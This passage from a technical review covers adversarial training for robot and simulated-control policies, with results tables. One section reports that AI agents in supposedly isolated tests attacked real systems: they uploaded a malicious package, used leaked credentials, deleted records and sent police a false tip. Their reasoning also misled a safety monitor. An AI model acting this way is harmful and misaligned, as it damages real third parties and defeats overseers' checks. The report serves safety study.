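The adversary simulated pushes through the robot's controller, which treats each leg as a spring with a damper. The adversary added an imaginary horizontal force to the measured one, so the legs gave way as if someone had shoved the body. This force was limited to 150 newtons, close to the robot's own weight. The adversary also had a slightly unusual goal. It tried to make the robot's learned model of its own movements predict badly, which tends to lower the return but isn't the same as trying to lower it directly.

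Kobayashi's main precaution was to let the training method set the adversary's strength. The method compares two predictions of what the robot will do next, one made with knowledge of the disturbance and one without, and weakens the adversary if the gap between them exceeds a tolerance. The strength can differ from state to state, and it stayed low in one group of states, probably those in which the robot was already off balance. Simpler precautions included a 30-second limit on episodes and software that ended them early if the body drifted too far or the forces on the legs grew too large. A person also watched the robot and had to stop it only a few times, when it seemed about to tip over or run out of cable.

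This worked for 160 episodes, or 80 minutes of robot time. The disturbances stayed mild for the first half and then grew. The robot learned to step along with a large push instead of trying to stay in place, and its return under large pushes rose from 682 at 40 minutes to 703 at 80, a small gain from a single robot. Kobayashi then continued to 240 episodes. The disturbances became more aggressive, the robot lost its balance more often, and the automatic adjustment reacted too slowly to correct the problem. He attributes the delay to bad episodes making up too small a share of the stored data to influence the update. If he is right, a safety mechanism that learns from accidents will react most slowly when accidents have been rare.

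Gu, Jia and Choset (2019), in *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, used a machine that is harder to break, a half-metre aluminium pendulum mounted between two motors on the same axis, one for the agent and one for the adversary. After about 300 episodes of training from scratch, the pendulum began to spin wildly, so they limited its speed to keep it from breaking. They don't say which motor was responsible, but the reward falls with the square of the speed, so the adversary's objective favours fast spinning. The motors also became very hot after half an hour, so they strapped cooling packs to them. As a compromise, they trained the policy for 1,500 episodes in simulation and only 300 on the pendulum, which kept early training, when the policy is clumsiest, off the hardware.

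Another way to limit the damage is to choose a task in which failure does little harm. In *Supervision via Competition* (Pinto, Davidson and Gupta, 2016), a two-armed Baxter robot learned to pick up objects while an adversary tried to dislodge them. One adversary shook the gripper, choosing among 15 combinations of hand position and direction, with the speed and size of the shake fixed in advance. Another used the robot's second arm to snatch the object, with 36 possible grips. The robot first learned to grasp without any adversary, and the adversary acted only after a grasp had succeeded. When the adversary won, the robot usually lost the object. The trained robot picked up 82% of new objects, against 68% for one trained without an adversary. This approach would be hard to apply to a walking robot, which can fall with its whole weight when it fails.

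### Learning as if an adversary were present

A developer might avoid the extra accidents by including the adversary only in the training calculations, not while the robot is acting. The penalties in SA-PPO and RADIAL already do this for false observations. Tessler and colleagues tried it for actions, in a test they call off-policy action robustness. The agent acts alone while it gathers data, but the update is computed as if an adversary will interfere.

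The assumption enters through the critic, the network that estimates the action values $Q(s,a)$. After each step, training moves that estimate towards a target: the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next. Let $a'$ be the agent's choice in the next state $s'$ and $\bar a'$ the adversary's. In the noisy version, where the robot executes a blend of the two, the target is

$$r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\,(1-\alpha)a'+\alpha\bar a'\big)$$

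and in the probabilistic version, where the adversary sometimes takes over completely, it is

$$r+\gamma\big[(1-\alpha)\,Q(s',a')+\alpha\,Q(s',\bar a')\big]$$

Neither formula requires the adversary to have acted, only that the critic can judge what would follow if it did.

The noisy version kept most of its benefit under this scheme, and having the adversary act added only a little stability. In the probabilistic version, the altered update did not produce the improvement unless the adversary also acted. Tessler and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. One plausible reason is that the probabilistic version's targets include actions for which the critic has little data. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and actions between $-1$ and $1$, the blended action is never more than 0.2 away from the agent's own, and ordinary exploration supplies data about actions that close. A takeover can be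 at the opposite end of the range, where an agent acting alone may never have tried an action, so the critic has to extrapolate. This would also explain another of their results. Training with the probabilistic version beat the ordinary baseline even without added exploration noise, which suggests that the takeovers provided the exploration.

This result is encouraging for someone with a real robot, but the evidence is limited. Tessler and colleagues ran the comparison in simulation and report it in plots, without giving numbers in the text. The agent would also still have the ordinary accidents of early training. And the method fails for the version that represents sudden shoves, which are the interventions a developer would most like to keep away from hardware.

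### Interventions that protect the agent

Taking control away from an agent can also make training safer. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, present a method called SAILR that does this and then removes the protection at deployment. The developer supplies a backup policy $\mu$, which may be useless at the task but must be safe from the starting position. For a small wheeled robot, it could simply brake. Let $\bar Q(s,a)$ be the estimated risk of reaching an unsafe state if the robot takes action $a$ now and follows $\mu$ from then on, with later failures discounted. SAILR overrides the agent's proposed action when

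$$\bar Q(s,a)-\bar Q(s,\mu)>\eta$$

that is, when the action is riskier than the backup's own choice by more than a threshold $\eta$. The comparison with the backup matters in states where even $\mu$ will probably fail. A rule that blocked every action above a fixed level of risk would keep control there without making anything safer.

After an override, the backup policy steers the robot, but the learning algorithm receives data in which the episode ended at the proposed action with a reward of $-1$. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO then learns to avoid actions that would trigger the override. If it learns this well enough, nothing triggers the override anymore, and the developer can remove it.

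Wagener and colleagues prove a bound on the risk that remains. Let $\hat\pi$ be the learned policy, and let $\varepsilon$ be the amount by which it falls short of the best return in the penalised version of the task. Then

$$\text{risk}(\hat\pi)\le \bar Q(d_0,\mu)+\frac{\sigma+\eta}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon$$

where $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $\sigma$ allows for error in the risk estimate. The deployed policy is therefore about as safe as the backup, provided that the last two terms are small. That is a demanding condition. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the middle term is 100 times $\sigma+\eta$, so a combined value of 0.001 already adds ten percentage points of risk. The last term is measured in units of return, which can reach 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, while a risk can't exceed 1. The learner has to come very close to the best possible return before the bound rules anything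 out.

A second bound covers the task itself. Compared with any other policy $\pi^*$, the learned one loses at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}P(\pi^*)+\varepsilon$$

where $P(\pi^*)$ is the discounted probability that $\pi^*$ would have triggered an override. If the best policy would trigger one with probability 1%, the first term costs up to 2 points of return out of a possible 100. The loss arises because the agent cannot explore places that the override puts off limits, however rewarding they are.

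Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. One earned reward for racing around a circle but had to stay inside a smaller area, and the other, a half-cheetah, had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. On the half-cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer safety violations during training than the standard methods for learning under constraints, and its deployed policies earned about as much reward as those of CPO, one of those methods. On the circling robot, SAILR earned more reward than all of these methods and was safer, both during training and afterwards.

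A training run without violations is poor evidence that the resulting policy is safe. One of Wagener and colleagues' override rules for the half-cheetah predicted the height of the restricted part after the next action and intervened if that height would be out of range. Training with this rule produced no violations, but the deployed policy was consistently unsafe. They think the rule sometimes left the agent in states where the rule would override every available action. An agent can't avoid the penalty once it reaches such a state, but it may still find it worthwhile to collect reward on the way there, and without the override the same route ends in a violation. Rules that planned several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe.

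SAILR can't replace an adversary, because it keeps the agent away from the states an adversary would force it into, so the agent gets little practice at recovering from them. A developer could use both, as Kobayashi did crudely with his emergency stop. Each rescue would then protect the robot but also cut short the experience the adversary was meant to provide.

### When the isolation fails

A physics simulator is well isolated without much deliberate effort, because simulated forces can't move real objects. Simulations for language-model agents that operate computers lack this protection, because a simulated network and the real internet accept the same commands, and a single wrong setting can connect them. This happened in 2026 during tests of Claude, Anthropic's language model. The cases below come from tests and internal use, not adversarial training, and nobody was intervening to lower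 the models' reward. They are relevant because a simulation protects outsiders only while it is cut off from real systems.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents, all from exercises built by the same outside partner. In each exercise, Claude had to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

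Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, in which the models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing the systems were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Telling an agent that it is in a simulation is therefore no substitute for isolating the simulation from real systems, and may do harm if the agent uses the statement to dismiss signs that something has gone wrong.

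The incidents also took a long time to find. One dated from January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, this time including reinforcement learning environments, and found no other case as severe. This gives some reassurance about training, although Claude itself did the second stage of the review. Anthropic also found that a newer monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated.

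*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers milder cases, with what Anthropic calls "minimal real-world impact" in a passage quoted by The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. In one case, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, an unreleased model submitted a real government form because the practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic discovered it more than two months later.

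Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It dropped some of the public tests and moved others to offline versions, according to a passage quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. The offline versions raise the roboticists' problem again, because a copy of a website will not behave exactly like the live one.

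## How a policy behaves once its training adversary is removed

Once the adversary is removed, an adversarially trained policy does better than an ordinary one in some published results ($J(\pi_A, 0) > J(\pi_0, 0)$) and worse in others.

### Leaning against a wind that has stopped

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) describes a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary blows on it from the north or the south. If the wind in a given state always comes from the same side, the robot learns to push back just hard enough to stay upright. When the wind stops, the robot keeps pushing, which may topple it.

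In an invented version with numbers, the robot chooses a sideways push $a$ and a speed, and the wind adds a force $w$, so the net sideways force is $a+w$. Walking fast earns 2, but the robot falls if the net force exceeds 0.4 in either direction. Walking slowly earns 1.2 and raises that limit to 0.6. A fall earns 0, and a robot that stays up loses 0.1 times the square of the net force. The robot can't sense the wind, so it must choose one push and one speed in advance.

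| Wind in training | Policy learned | Score in no wind | Score in wind +0.5 | Score in wind −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fast, $a = 0$ | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always +0.5 | Fast, $a = -0.5$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| +0.5 or −0.5, equally often | Slow, $a = 0$ | 1.2 | 1.175 | 1.175 |

The robot trained on a single wind finishes training with a perfect score but falls over as soon as the air is still. It would also have fallen in the opposite wind, so it isn't robust in any useful sense. The robot trained on both winds earns more on average by walking slowly without leaning, which earns 1.175 every time. No single push brings both winds within the 0.4 that fast walking tolerates, so a fast, leaning robot would earn 2 in one wind and 0 in the other, an average of 1.

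Both of these policies score worse in calm air than the one trained without wind, but for different reasons. One leans, a mistake that training against a more varied adversary would have corrected. The other walks slowly because this protects it from the wind, and more training wouldn't change that unless the robot could sense the wind and lean only when necessary.

Vinitsky and colleagues argue that adding randomness to a single adversary doesn't solve the problem. Learned adversaries usually draw their forces from a bell curve centered on one value. If the curve is narrow, the robot can cancel the central force. If it is wide, the forces roughly cancel out from one step to the next, and the robot learns to expect them to average to zero. Neither case prepares it for a strong, steady force that might come from either side.

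### Training against several adversaries

As a remedy, Vinitsky and colleagues propose RAP, which trains the agent against a population of adversaries. They start several adversaries from different random weights and pick one at random for each episode. The agent learns from every episode, while each adversary learns only from the episodes it took part in. If the agent starts compensating for one adversary's push, another can gain by pushing the other way. Apart from the starting weights and the randomness of training, nothing in the method makes the adversaries differ. Each adversary adds its own action to the agent's, much as in Tessler's noisy version. The added action has a limit of 0.25, while the agent's own actions range from $-1$ to 1.

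To check for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues trained agents from several random seeds and then swapped the adversaries between runs. Agents trained against one adversary scored well against their own but very badly against those from other runs, even though all the adversaries had the same powers. Agents trained against three adversaries still performed well after the swap. This might only be because adversaries in a group are weaker, since each gets less training. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and point to tests with no adversary, in which they changed the robots' physics instead.

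The validation tasks, also used to choose settings, scaled the mass of the torso and the friction of every part. Eight held-out tests gave some parts the highest friction in the range and the rest the lowest. The table shows average returns over ten seeds. The domain randomisation agents had trained on the same ranges of mass and friction as the validation tasks, so they are a demanding comparison.

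| Task | Plain PPO | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah, validation | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
| HalfCheetah, held-out | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, validation | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
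| Ant, held-out | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training with a single adversary lowered the validation score on Hopper by 7% but nearly doubled the held-out score, and it made almost no difference on HalfCheetah. Populations of adversaries did better on both, but on Ant's held-out tests five adversaries were no better than one. On Hopper, held-out scores rose as the number of adversaries increased to three and then generally declined, perhaps because the total amount of training stayed the same and each adversary got a smaller share.

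The Hopper average also combines two very different sets of results. On five of the eight held-out tests, agents trained against three adversaries scored between 2,080 and 2,240, about five times as much as plain PPO and well above domain randomisation. On the other three they scored about 600, barely more than plain PPO, while domain randomisation stayed between 1,560 and 1,710 throughout. Two of those three tests gave the robot a high-friction foot. The third is labelled as a low-friction test, but the results list the last two tests in the wrong order. If their labels were swapped, the robot would have had a high-friction foot in all three failures and in none of the successes. An adversary that can only add small forces at the joints may be unable to reproduce the effects of high foot friction.

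On HalfCheetah, domain randomisation did much worse than no protection when the friction in training ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 times the normal value. The agent learned to do well on slippery floors at the expense of other floors. With a range of 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method. Random disturbances may also be a poor substitute for an adversary when the test includes one. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (2026), a spacecraft policy fine-tuned on random disturbances landed less precisely under attack than an adversarially trained one, although the attack stayed within the same bounds.

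These results only partly test the wind example because the adversary was gone but the physics had also changed. For HalfCheetah and Ant, the validation range didn't include normal friction. The results show that what an agent learns from one adversary carries over unevenly to new conditions, but not how well the robots moved on the floor they had trained on.

### Findings that adversarial training raises clean return

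Pinto and colleagues did test on the original floor, and their results favour the adversary. They trained 50 policies per task from different random starting weights and compared RARL with ordinary TRPO. Without any disturbance, RARL had the higher mean return on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer, a three-link robot in a thick liquid. On the pole-balancing task, InvertedPendulum, the methods did about equally well. The best policy from each method gives a more even picture:

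| Method | InvertedPendulum | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TRPO | 1,000 | 5,093 | 358 | 3,614 | 5,418 |
| RARL | 1,000 | 5,444 | 354 | 3,590 | 5,854 |

RARL's best policy leads by 7 or 8% on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and trails by about 1% on Swimmer and Hopper. On those last two tasks the average policy improved but the best one did not, which suggests that RARL mainly made bad training runs rarer. That is valuable, especially since Pinto and colleagues note that only a small fraction of runs on Walker2d produce a stable walk. But a developer who can train 50 policies and keep the best would gain little from RARL on Swimmer and Hopper. The methods may also have had unequal amounts of practice, because Pinto and colleagues matched them by iterations, and one RARL iteration can contain several updates to the agent.

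The policies were also tested after training with no adversary present and with changes to the torso's mass and the friction. RARL did better than TRPO across most combinations of mass and friction on Hopper and HalfCheetah, but the single adversary used by Vinitsky and colleagues helped little on HalfCheetah and had mixed effects on Hopper.

Tessler and colleagues were surprised that, even without disturbances, both the probabilistic and the noisy version beat DDPG, the ordinary algorithm they had built on, in most of their tasks. The exception was InvertedPendulum, where the probabilistic version failed. They suspect the adversary's strength and the settings, which they had tuned only on Hopper. These explanations are compatible, since the adversary's strength is itself a setting.

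There is a limit to what a clean gain can mean. No policy can have a higher clean return than the best policy for calm conditions:

$$J(\pi_A,0)\;\le\;\max_{\pi}J(\pi,0)$$

If an adversarially trained policy beats an ordinary one in calm conditions, then ordinary training must have stopped short of the highest possible calm score. In the wind example, ordinary training reached that maximum, so an adversary could only lower the calm score. On real tasks, ordinary training often falls short, and an adversary may then help the agent find a better policy than it otherwise would. This kind of gain should shrink as ordinary algorithms improve.

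### Why the findings differ

An adversary might help by taking the agent to states it would not otherwise have visited. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, give this explanation for their results on a simulated electricity network. Their agent sets batteries, capacitors and other devices to keep voltages near normal, and the adversary falsifies the voltage readings. Without attacks, the reward, where closer to zero is better, was $-7.11$ after ordinary training and $-6.88$ or $-6.73$ after training with one of two kinds of attack. Under whichever of the two attacks hurt each agent more, the reward fell to $-23.34$ for the ordinary agent and to $-10.35$ and $-9.16$ for the others. Adversarial training clearly protected the agent against these attacks, but the 3 to 5% gain without attacks is less certain, because they trained only one model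 of each kind, and two ordinary runs could differ by that much.

If exploration alone explained the gains, random noise should work about as well as an adversary. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) includes that comparison, with TD3, an improved version of DDPG, as the ordinary algorithm. Adding random noise to the actions during training raised the clean return on HalfCheetah from 9,745 to 11,167 but lowered it by 3 to 9% on Ant, Walker2d and Hopper. So extra exploration probably explains some gains on some tasks.

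Tessler and colleagues favour regularisation as the explanation, meaning anything in training that discourages a network from depending on fine details. A policy that must still work when its actions come out slightly wrong can't rely on perfectly timed steps, and may be easier to learn as a result. Their best evidence comes from the test that used the adversary only in the update, where extra exploration can't explain the noisy version's success. The probabilistic version failed that test, so the two versions may improve clean return in different ways.

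The design of the adversary also matters. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that RARL succeeded with a single adversary because Pinto's team chose by hand where the forces would act, such as on the feet. That can't be the whole reason, because Tessler's noisy adversary worked through the agent's actions and still produced gains in tests without an adversary. Tessler's adversary was weaker, though, with a weight of 0.1, and the learning algorithm was different.

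Timing may be as important as strength. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, plotted the states that a walking robot visited during adversarial training. With an unrestrained adversary, many of them had a low torso, poor balance and almost no forward speed. The lost practice would lower the robot's clean return even if it never learned to lean. Their method, RACER, penalises the adversary when the robot is already close to falling:

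$$r_{\text{adv}} = -\big(r_{\text{agent}} + R(s)\big)$$

Here $R(s)$ measures how risky the state is, using quantities such as torso height and speed. Training with an adversary that eased off in risky states gave much higher returns on the walking task than training with one that ignored risk, and an adversary that attacked harder in those states gave the lowest returns. After training, Wu and colleagues froze each policy and trained a fresh adversary against it. RACER's return under that attack was 300 on the walking task, compared with 261 for an undisturbed policy trained with SAC, the ordinary algorithm. The difference is smaller than the spread between the five seeds, but there is no sign that the protection lowered returns in calm conditions.

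Finally, some of the disagreement probably comes from tuning. Tessler and colleagues considered five adversary strengths, four update ratios and three kinds of exploration on Hopper. They chose between them by testing without an adversary on body masses absent from training, which favours settings that do well when there is no attack. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* reports very different results from its own runs of their methods. On each task, the better of the two versions had a much lower clean return than TD3, with 705 against 5,548 on Ant and 1,461 against 9,745 on HalfCheetah. The losses were much smaller on Hopper. On Ant and HalfCheetah, the policies also did worse than TD3 under the strongest attack, so they lost clean return without gaining robustness. If the comparison kept the original DDPG, some of the gap would reflect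 the older algorithm. Researchers also have more reason to tune their own method than a rival's.

Their own method, OA-TD3, raised both the clean return and the return under the strongest attack on all four robots, with clean returns of 6,228 on Ant and 12,088 on HalfCheetah. It keeps two value estimates, one for calm conditions and one for the worst permitted change to the action, and improves a weighted mixture of them. When the two estimates would change the network in opposite directions, OA-TD3 removes the conflicting part of each change. Without this step, the clean return dropped to 10,458 on HalfCheetah and fell slightly below that of ordinary TD3 on Hopper. This suggests that there is a trade-off during training, even though OA-TD3's final scores don't show one.

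### What protection costs in calm conditions

The most detailed recent measurements of the trade-off concern false observations. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary SAC with two versions of their own method, VALT, which derives the adversary from the agent's value estimates and so needs no second learner. For each method, they tested the agent with the median result without an attack and under eight kinds of attack. The figures below for performance under attack are the lowest average return across the eight attacks.

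| Task | SAC, clean | SAC, attacked | VALT-EPS, clean | VALT-EPS, attacked | VALT-SOFT, clean | VALT-SOFT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 10,985 | −51 | 6,027 | 4,647 | 5,881 | 3,584 |
| Hopper | 3,199 | 2,979 | 3,297 | 3,212 | 3,228 | 2,986 |
| Walker2d | 5,866 | 337 | 5,901 | 3,442 | 5,604 | 4,981 |
| Ant | 6,583 | −1,953 | 6,332 | 1,487 | 6,719 | 2,757 |

Protection greatly reduced the clean return only on HalfCheetah, where VALT-EPS lowered it by 45%. On Walker2d and Ant, the protected policies gained thousands of points under attack and lost little or nothing without one. Protection could add little on Hopper because ordinary SAC already withstood these attacks.

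Another result from the same experiments helps explain the HalfCheetah scores. Uniform random noise in the observations, not chosen by an adversary, cut ordinary SAC's score from 10,985 to 6,411, while VALT-EPS lost almost nothing and scored 5,900. The fast gait apparently depends on accurate sensor readings. Like the fast walk in the wind example, it earns high reward in calm conditions but leaves little room for error. A developer whose sensors are about that noisy would give up only about 500 points by choosing the protected policy, far fewer than the clean test suggests.

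The loss in clean return also depends on how good the ordinary policy was. On HalfCheetah, Nakanishi and colleagues measured a clean return of 5,917 for ordinary PPO and 5,082 for PPO trained with ATLA and a smoothness penalty. The loss was only 14%, mostly because ordinary PPO had never learned the fast gait. Clean return can also fall when no adversary intervenes. SAC with only a penalty on sensitivity to false observations had a clean return of 6,350, close to VALT's.

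Some defences reduce a policy's performance more than the attacks they are meant to stop. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark, reports this for two defences, OutlierClip and AdversarialDetector. On a simulated motorway, attacks had little effect on an undefended SAC policy, but both defences substantially reduced its performance by distorting its observations. Neither defence is a form of adversarial training, but adversarial training may likewise reduce performance for little benefit where an ordinary policy already copes with attacks.

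Attack strength in training also affects clean return. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* took a HalfCheetah policy that had already learned to run and trained it further against false observations. Policies trained at one constant strength did well when tested at that strength, but lost much of their robustness at much weaker or stronger ones. Drawing the strength at random made the policies less specialised, just as training against a population of adversaries makes a policy less specialised to pushes from one direction.

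The method the paper proposes adjusts the strength from state to state, so that a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the worst-case and the clean return always remains achievable. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to Tessler's.) Suppose a robot could earn 2,000 undisturbed and 500 under the worst attack. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the attack must leave a well-adapted policy able to earn at least $500 + 0.6 \times 1{,}500 = 1{,}400$. Training of this kind favours a safer choice over a more rewarding one roughly when

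$$\text{gain in worst-case return} \;>\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\text{loss in clean return}$$

In the wind example, walking slowly gains 1.175 in the worst case and loses 0.8 in calm air, so the robot would slow down if $\alpha$ were below about 0.59 and keep walking fast above that. The developer can therefore use $\alpha$ to set how much clean return to give up for protection. On HalfCheetah, values between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 was best. The policy trained with 0.6 beat the ones trained at random strengths both with and without an attack, though the comparison covers one robot and three training seeds.

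## Weaknesses that adversarial training can add

A robot trained to cope with false sensor readings may handle an icy floor no better than an ordinary robot, in which case the protection is just narrower than its developer hoped. It may also handle the ice worse. Training has then done damage that would escape both a test in calm conditions and a test with the original adversary. If $\mu$ is a disturbance that the adversary never used in training, adversarial training has added a weakness when

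$$J(\pi_A,\mu)<J(\pi_0,\mu)$$

Researchers have reported something like this for a real robot, a simulated car and several Atari games. The experiments vary a lot in how directly they test the inequality, and the Atari evidence comes from one researcher, Ezgi Korkmaz.

### A robot that follows its operator

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, put adversarially trained networks on a real four-wheeled robot. The robot had to follow a person at a distance of about a metre, and the person switched it on and off with hand gestures. Its two networks learned from recorded laser scans and camera images labelled with the right answers, which is supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning. The results therefore apply to reinforcement learning only to the extent that the problems come from the networks themselves and not from how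 an agent gathers experience.

One network turned a laser scan of 541 distance readings into one of seven commands, such as "stay", "forward" or "left backward". To stop it from driving into things, Lechner and colleagues defined safety domains, which are sets of scans that show an object close ahead, and trained the network never to answer them with a forward command. The loss was

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)+\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{\tilde x\in D_i}\mathcal L\big(z_i,f(\tilde x)\big)$$

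The first term is the usual average loss over the examples. In the second term, $D_i$ is a safety domain, $z_i$ is a permitted answer, and the maximum picks out the worst scan in the domain. If every domain is a small ball around a training example, the second term is ordinary adversarial training. Lechner and colleagues bounded the maximum with interval calculations like RADIAL's, so the finished network came with a guarantee. They tried three levels of strictness.

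| Training | Scans that rule out driving forward | Accuracy on unseen scans | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | Three neighbouring rays within 20 cm, the rest within 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2 | One ray within 20 cm, the rest within 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | One ray within 20 cm, the rest within 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The standard network completed all seven scenarios, but an attack on its laser readings could make it choose "forward" with a large object 10 cm in front of the robot. The other three networks were immune to this attack. Nobody attacked the robot during the scenarios, so the trials measured how much the guarantee reduced normal performance, but not how much it helped under attack. They also recorded only success or failure, so a robot that refused to enter a narrow hallway counted the same as one that hit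 the wall.

The second network classified the operator's gestures. Lechner and colleagues trained it against changes of up to $\epsilon$ steps in each pixel's colour values, on a scale from 0 to 255. Over seven more scenarios, the robot misread 2 gestures after standard training, 2 with $\epsilon=1$ and 18 with $\epsilon=2$, even though a person can't see a change of two steps. The network trained with $\epsilon=2$ had not become robust either. It classified only 32.5% of the attacked training images correctly, less than the roughly 45% it would have scored by always answering "idle". Lechner and colleagues had retrained only the last few layers of an existing network, which may not have been enough for it to learn the task under attack.

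### What the error theorem proves

The same paper offers a theory of where such errors should appear. It defines three kinds, using a threshold $\eta$ above which a loss counts as an error:

- A transient error is a single input with a loss above $\eta$, although every other input within a small distance has a loss below it. On a robot, this might be one wrong command in a run of good ones.
- A systematic error is a loss above $\eta$ on every input, as when the steering always pulls to the left.
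- A conditional error is a set of inputs on which the average loss is above $\eta$ while the average over all other inputs is below it. A robot that goes wrong only in hallways would be an example.

The theorem concerns conditional errors. If $U$ is the union of all the safety domains, then after training

$$\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L\mid x\in U\big]\;\le\;\mathbb E\big[\mathcal L\mid x\notin U\big]$$

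The proof is short. Training stops only when the worst loss in every domain is at most some value $\delta$, so the average loss inside is at most $\delta$ too. Lechner and colleagues then assume that the network can't fit its training data to a loss below $\delta$, and that it does no better on new data than on training data. It follows that the average loss outside is at least $\delta$. (The theorem states the first assumption for the total loss, including the safety term, but the proof needs it for the ordinary examples alone.)

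So the result is close to a restatement of its assumptions, and it compares two regions of one network's inputs rather than a hardened network with an ordinary one. In an invented example, an ordinary network has an average loss of 0.10 everywhere, and a hardened one has 0.01 inside the domains and 0.05 outside. The theorem holds, even though the hardened network has a lower average loss in both regions.

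A further argument compares the hardened network with the ordinary one. It assumes that training on one input has no effect on inputs more than some distance $K$ away, and that retraining a network leaves its expected loss at each input about the same. Under these assumptions, any input where the hardened network is worse must lie within $K$ of a safety domain, because otherwise the domain could not have affected it. The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round. The argument shows where any damage would be, but not that there will be any. The first assumption is also doubtful for neural networks, which use the same weights for all inputs.

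The robot's behaviour mostly fitted the prediction. The level 1 and level 2 networks failed only while driving forward, the behaviour the safety domains restrict, and the networks trained at stricter levels failed in every scenario where the level 1 network did. The gesture errors were spread over all seven scenarios, including the plainest ones. Lechner and colleagues had also expected this, since small domains scattered across all the data should produce scattered errors.

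### Driving in autumn and at night

Larger networks and better training methods might remove the loss of accuracy that adversarial training causes. To test this, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained 456 models in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, again with supervised learning. Their driving experiment comes closest to testing the inequality at the start of this section. Networks learned to predict the curvature of the road from images that a human driver had recorded in summer and winter, while an adversary changed each pixel by up to 8 steps. Each network then steered a simulated car for 400 runs, half in summer and winter and half in autumn or at night.

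Most of the ordinary networks drove all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. Larger networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, tolerated more adversarial training than the baseline, but no network drove safely after training against the strongest attacks. In the unfamiliar conditions, adversarial training made every type of network worse, especially in autumn. The adversary never produced a change of season, so this looks like an added weakness. But part of the drop may be a general loss of driving skill, since heavily hardened networks also crashed more in summer and winter.

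Results on the gesture task were much better than in 2021. After ordinary training, the largest vision transformer correctly classified 85.9% of new images and 20.8% of attacked validation images. Lechner and colleagues also trained it with pixel changes of up to 8 steps and adversarial weight perturbation, which disturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs. The two figures rose to 88.9% and 89.7%. The best ordinary network, a small transformer, reached 94.1% on new images but 0.8% under attack. For anyone who expects attacks, losing five percentage points on new images to gain almost ninety under attack seems worthwhile. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's overall conclusion that the loss of accuracy outweighs the gains by an order of magnitude, though that conclusion does fit the driving results.

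Increasing the network's size helped less when it needed a guarantee. On the laser-scan task, widening the network improved accuracy by only a few percentage points. No network with a guarantee averaged above 80%, the level Lechner and colleagues consider necessary for acceptable behaviour on the real robot, while ordinary networks reached almost 86%.

### Atari policies under brightness, blur and rotation

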